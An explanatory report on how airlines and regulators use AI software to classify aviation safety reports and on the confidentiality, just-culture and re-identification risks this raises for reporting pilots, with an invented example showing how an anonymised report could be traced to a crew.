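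In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposal, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, calls for AI systems whose workings are transparent and open to scrutiny. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable where people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. This standard would favour the old Air France tool, which displayed the weight of each word, over BERT or an LLM. It seems too strict for a tool that only suggests codes, because an analyst can compare each suggestion with the report. It is more persuasive for a tool that discards reports, because nobody checks its decisions against the reports.

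There is a strong case for light regulation when people still read every report in time to act on it. When they stop reading some reports, the airline should have to show how many serious ones it will miss by relying on the tool, and someone outside the airline should check the evidence. The current rules leave it to the airline and its inspectors to notice when this change happens.

Authorities across Europe may eventually use EASA's planned software modules for coding and risk classification. But EASA's position on qualification covers tools "used by approved organisations", and an aviation authority is not an approved organisation. In the same paper, EASA advises authorities to identify where they use AI in their own processes, but it does not say who should qualify those tools.

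## How are reporters protected when software reads their reports?

A captain who reports crossing a runway line without clearance gives his airline and the aviation authority written evidence of his own mistake. He is more likely to report it if he trusts them not to use the report against him. The European Union's occurrence-reporting regulation and several US rules therefore limit who may see such a report and what they may do with it. Most of these protections predate LLMs, and they deal only briefly, if at all, with the outside companies that may now process the text.

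### Trust and willingness to report

*The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* describes a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, of whom 84% trusted their airline to treat honest mistakes fairly and 33% had at some point failed to report safety information or left some of it out. Among Australian pilots, the comparable figures were 57% and 53%. *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, a survey of 270 pilots, found even lower trust and that the main reason for under-reporting was fear of reprisal from the employer. Europe and Australia differ in more than their laws, so the comparison does not prove that legal protection made the European pilots more willing to report.

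Confidentiality may matter less than what happens after a report. In *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026), former NTSB member John Goglia says most safety reports are not truly anonymous because colleagues can work out the source from the context. He thinks people stop reporting mainly when nobody responds. Antonio Cortés, a human-factors specialist, adds that a rumour of unfair treatment can discourage a whole group of colleagues from reporting, even if the employer disciplined the person for something unrelated.

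### Just culture in law and practice

In a "just culture", an organisation does not punish front-line staff for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but it does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The EU regulation makes this a legal duty. An airline may not penalise the tired captain on the basis of his report if he misheard the clearance, but he could lose that protection if he heard "hold short" and crossed anyway to save time.

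The duty also covers people mentioned in the report, such as the first officer. Member states must generally not bring proceedings over an inadvertent infringement that they learn of only through a report. National criminal law can override this, and the rule does not stop a third party, such as an injured passenger, from suing. Each organisation must consult staff representatives before adopting its internal just-culture rules, and employees can complain to a designated national body if their employer breaks them. The UK has kept these provisions in its version of Article 16, *Protection of the information source*.

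An article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary reports that just-culture principles in the United States have mostly not spread beyond pilots and dispatchers. A pilot who reports a mistake may get a debriefing or time in a simulator. Mechanics and controllers almost unanimously said that their programmes offered few such remedies, and that those they did offer often were, or felt like, punishment.

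### Confidentiality and limits on use

Under the EU regulation, an organisation may use information from a report only to maintain or improve safety. Staff outside the small group that handles reports may see personal details only when an investigation absolutely requires it. National databases must not contain names or addresses.

Removing these details makes a report "disidentified", a weaker standard than "anonymised". An anonymised report also omits anything else that would let a reader infer who was involved, including the airline's name. The regulation requires records to include the date, place, aircraft registration and call sign where they apply, so anyone with a disidentified record and the airline's roster can look up the crew.

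In the United States, ASRS goes further and removes company names as well as personal names, according to NASA (2021). Reporters write their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy.

Reporters can use the stamped strip to prove that they filed a report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

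The FAA is not allowed to use an ASRS report in enforcement, but it can still act on the same event if it learns about it from another source, such as the controller. It may then find that the captain broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he did so inadvertently, had no such finding against him in the previous five years, and sent the report within ten days. This waiver of penalties does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

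Part 193 of the US aviation rules protects information that people give the FAA voluntarily, provided the FAA first finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it. Under the section *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the agency then withholds the information from freedom-of-information requests, though a court can order its release. Another section, *How may I submit safety or security information and have it protected*, leaves limits on enforcement to other rules. Part 193 governs what the FAA discloses, so it does not determine what an airline may send to a software company.

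### What automated analysis changes

An airline that uses a commercial LLM may send each narrative to the supplier's computers. The supplier may keep a copy for a time, and its staff may be able to read it. The preamble to the EU regulation allows organisations, particularly small ones, to outsource report analysis to specialised entities that the national authority has approved. These entities should follow the same confidentiality principles, and the airline remains responsible. It is unclear whether a general LLM supplier counts as such an entity.

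Training a model on the narratives creates a longer-lasting risk, because deleting the original file would not remove what the model had learned from it. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA warn in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that AI models may inadvertently expose personal data. A classifier that returns only category codes is unlikely to do this, but a model that writes summaries might reproduce an unusual passage from a report.

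Software also makes it easier to search reports for particular admissions. A safety office could train a classifier to find reports in which pilots admit setting the wing flaps wrongly, and use the results to improve a checklist. But a manager with access to the same tool and the rosters could identify captains who had made the error twice. EU law forbids using this information against them, though a captain who later missed a promotion would struggle to prove that the search had played a part.

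### Re-identifying an invented report

Suppose a public database contains this version of the tired captain's report, filed under November and the name of the airport:

> Last leg of a 4 leg day, 40 min late after a sick pax got off. We were taxing over the hold line for rwy 27 when the FO saw an acft on short final and I stopped. Twr sent it around.

The report names no person, airline or flight. Someone could still compare it with other records, as in this table of invented figures:

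| Clue | Record to compare | Flights that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| November, at this airport | Timetable | 6,000 |
| Taxiing out when an aircraft approaching runway 27 went around | Flight tracks | 40 |
| About 40 minutes late | Actual departure times | 3 |
| Fourth leg of the crew's day | Airline roster | 1 |

An outsider could narrow a report down to three flights, because flight tracks are widely available. *OpenSky Report 2025* (2025), for example, is about tracks that a network of volunteers collects. An airline employee with access to the roster could find the captain's name and that of the first officer, who did not write the report.

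A patient person could always have identified the reporter behind one report, but AI agents that search the web could attempt this for thousands. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used such agents to re-identify participants in a published set of interviews. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and *AgentDoxx* (2026) examine the same threat in other text. Nobody appears to have measured how often such agents would succeed with aviation safety reports.

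The details that make a report more useful may also make it easier to trace to the reporter. EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) encourages reporters to explain the pressures they faced and why their actions made sense at the time, and notes that some organisations use AI to prompt them for missing context. The sick passenger and the late departure are details of this kind.

### Protective measures and their costs

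**Removing names before processing** takes little effort, but software will miss some. If 5,000 of an airline's reports contain a name and the software overlooks 2% of them, 100 reports with names will reach the supplier. Removing context protects people better but loses information. Without "40 min late", the invented report would fit perhaps six flights instead of one, but an analyst would no longer know that the crew may have been rushing.

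**Self-hosting a model** keeps narratives on the airline's own computers. The FAA's paper to ICAO recommends this for control over versions, but it also helps with confidentiality. The airline needs suitable hardware and staff, and a weaker model may miss more reports. For example, if the self-hosted model found 90% of 200 fuel contamination reports and a commercial one found 95%, the airline would miss 20 instead of 10. Self-hosting also doesn't stop the airline's own managers from misusing the narratives.

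A contract with a software supplier can set a date for deleting the reports, limit which of the supplier's staff may open them and forbid using them to train models. The Flight Safety Foundation advises organisations to clarify data rights and plan how they would leave a supplier. A small airline may have little power to negotiate, and it can rarely check for itself that the supplier has deleted everything.

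Access logs record who searched for what. They can deter misuse only if someone independent of management reads them, and they reveal it only after it has happened. A stricter tool could hide results that involve fewer than five reports. That would make it harder to single people out, but it would also have hidden the two reports of children falling from boarding stairs.

**Agreements with staff unions** can define permitted searches and ban the use of results in discipline or performance reviews. ECA and IFALPA want professionals' data used only with the professionals' specific collective consent and under periodic oversight. They also want professionals to share in any commercial benefit. They give recorded flight data as their example, but the same terms could cover report narratives. Negotiation takes time, and the airline may have to reopen it for each new use, but that delay could also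 prevent a tool approved for finding hazards from gradually being used to assess pilots.

### Do people report less when software processes their reports?

No published study appears to have measured whether pilots or controllers report less, or write differently, when they know that software will process their reports. The closest evidence is an EASA survey about eight hypothetical uses of AI, none of which involved analysing safety reports (Berlenga, 2025, in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). Two thirds of the aviation professionals surveyed rejected at least one use, and their reasons included data protection and a sense of personal invasion.

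Using software to read reports could make people less candid or more willing to report. A captain who fears a search for repeated mistakes might leave out that he misheard a clearance, which would also make the report harder to classify correctly. But if software helps the safety office reply within a day instead of a month, people may report more, as Goglia's emphasis on responsiveness suggests.

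An airline could test whether the tool affects reporting by telling all its staff about it but introducing it at some bases before others. It could then compare voluntary reports per 1,000 flights, and have analysts who don't know which base a report came from count how many reporters describe their own mistakes. The bases would have to be large. If otherwise similar bases filed 400 and 340 reports, the difference would probably not be chance, but a difference between 40 and 34 easily could be.
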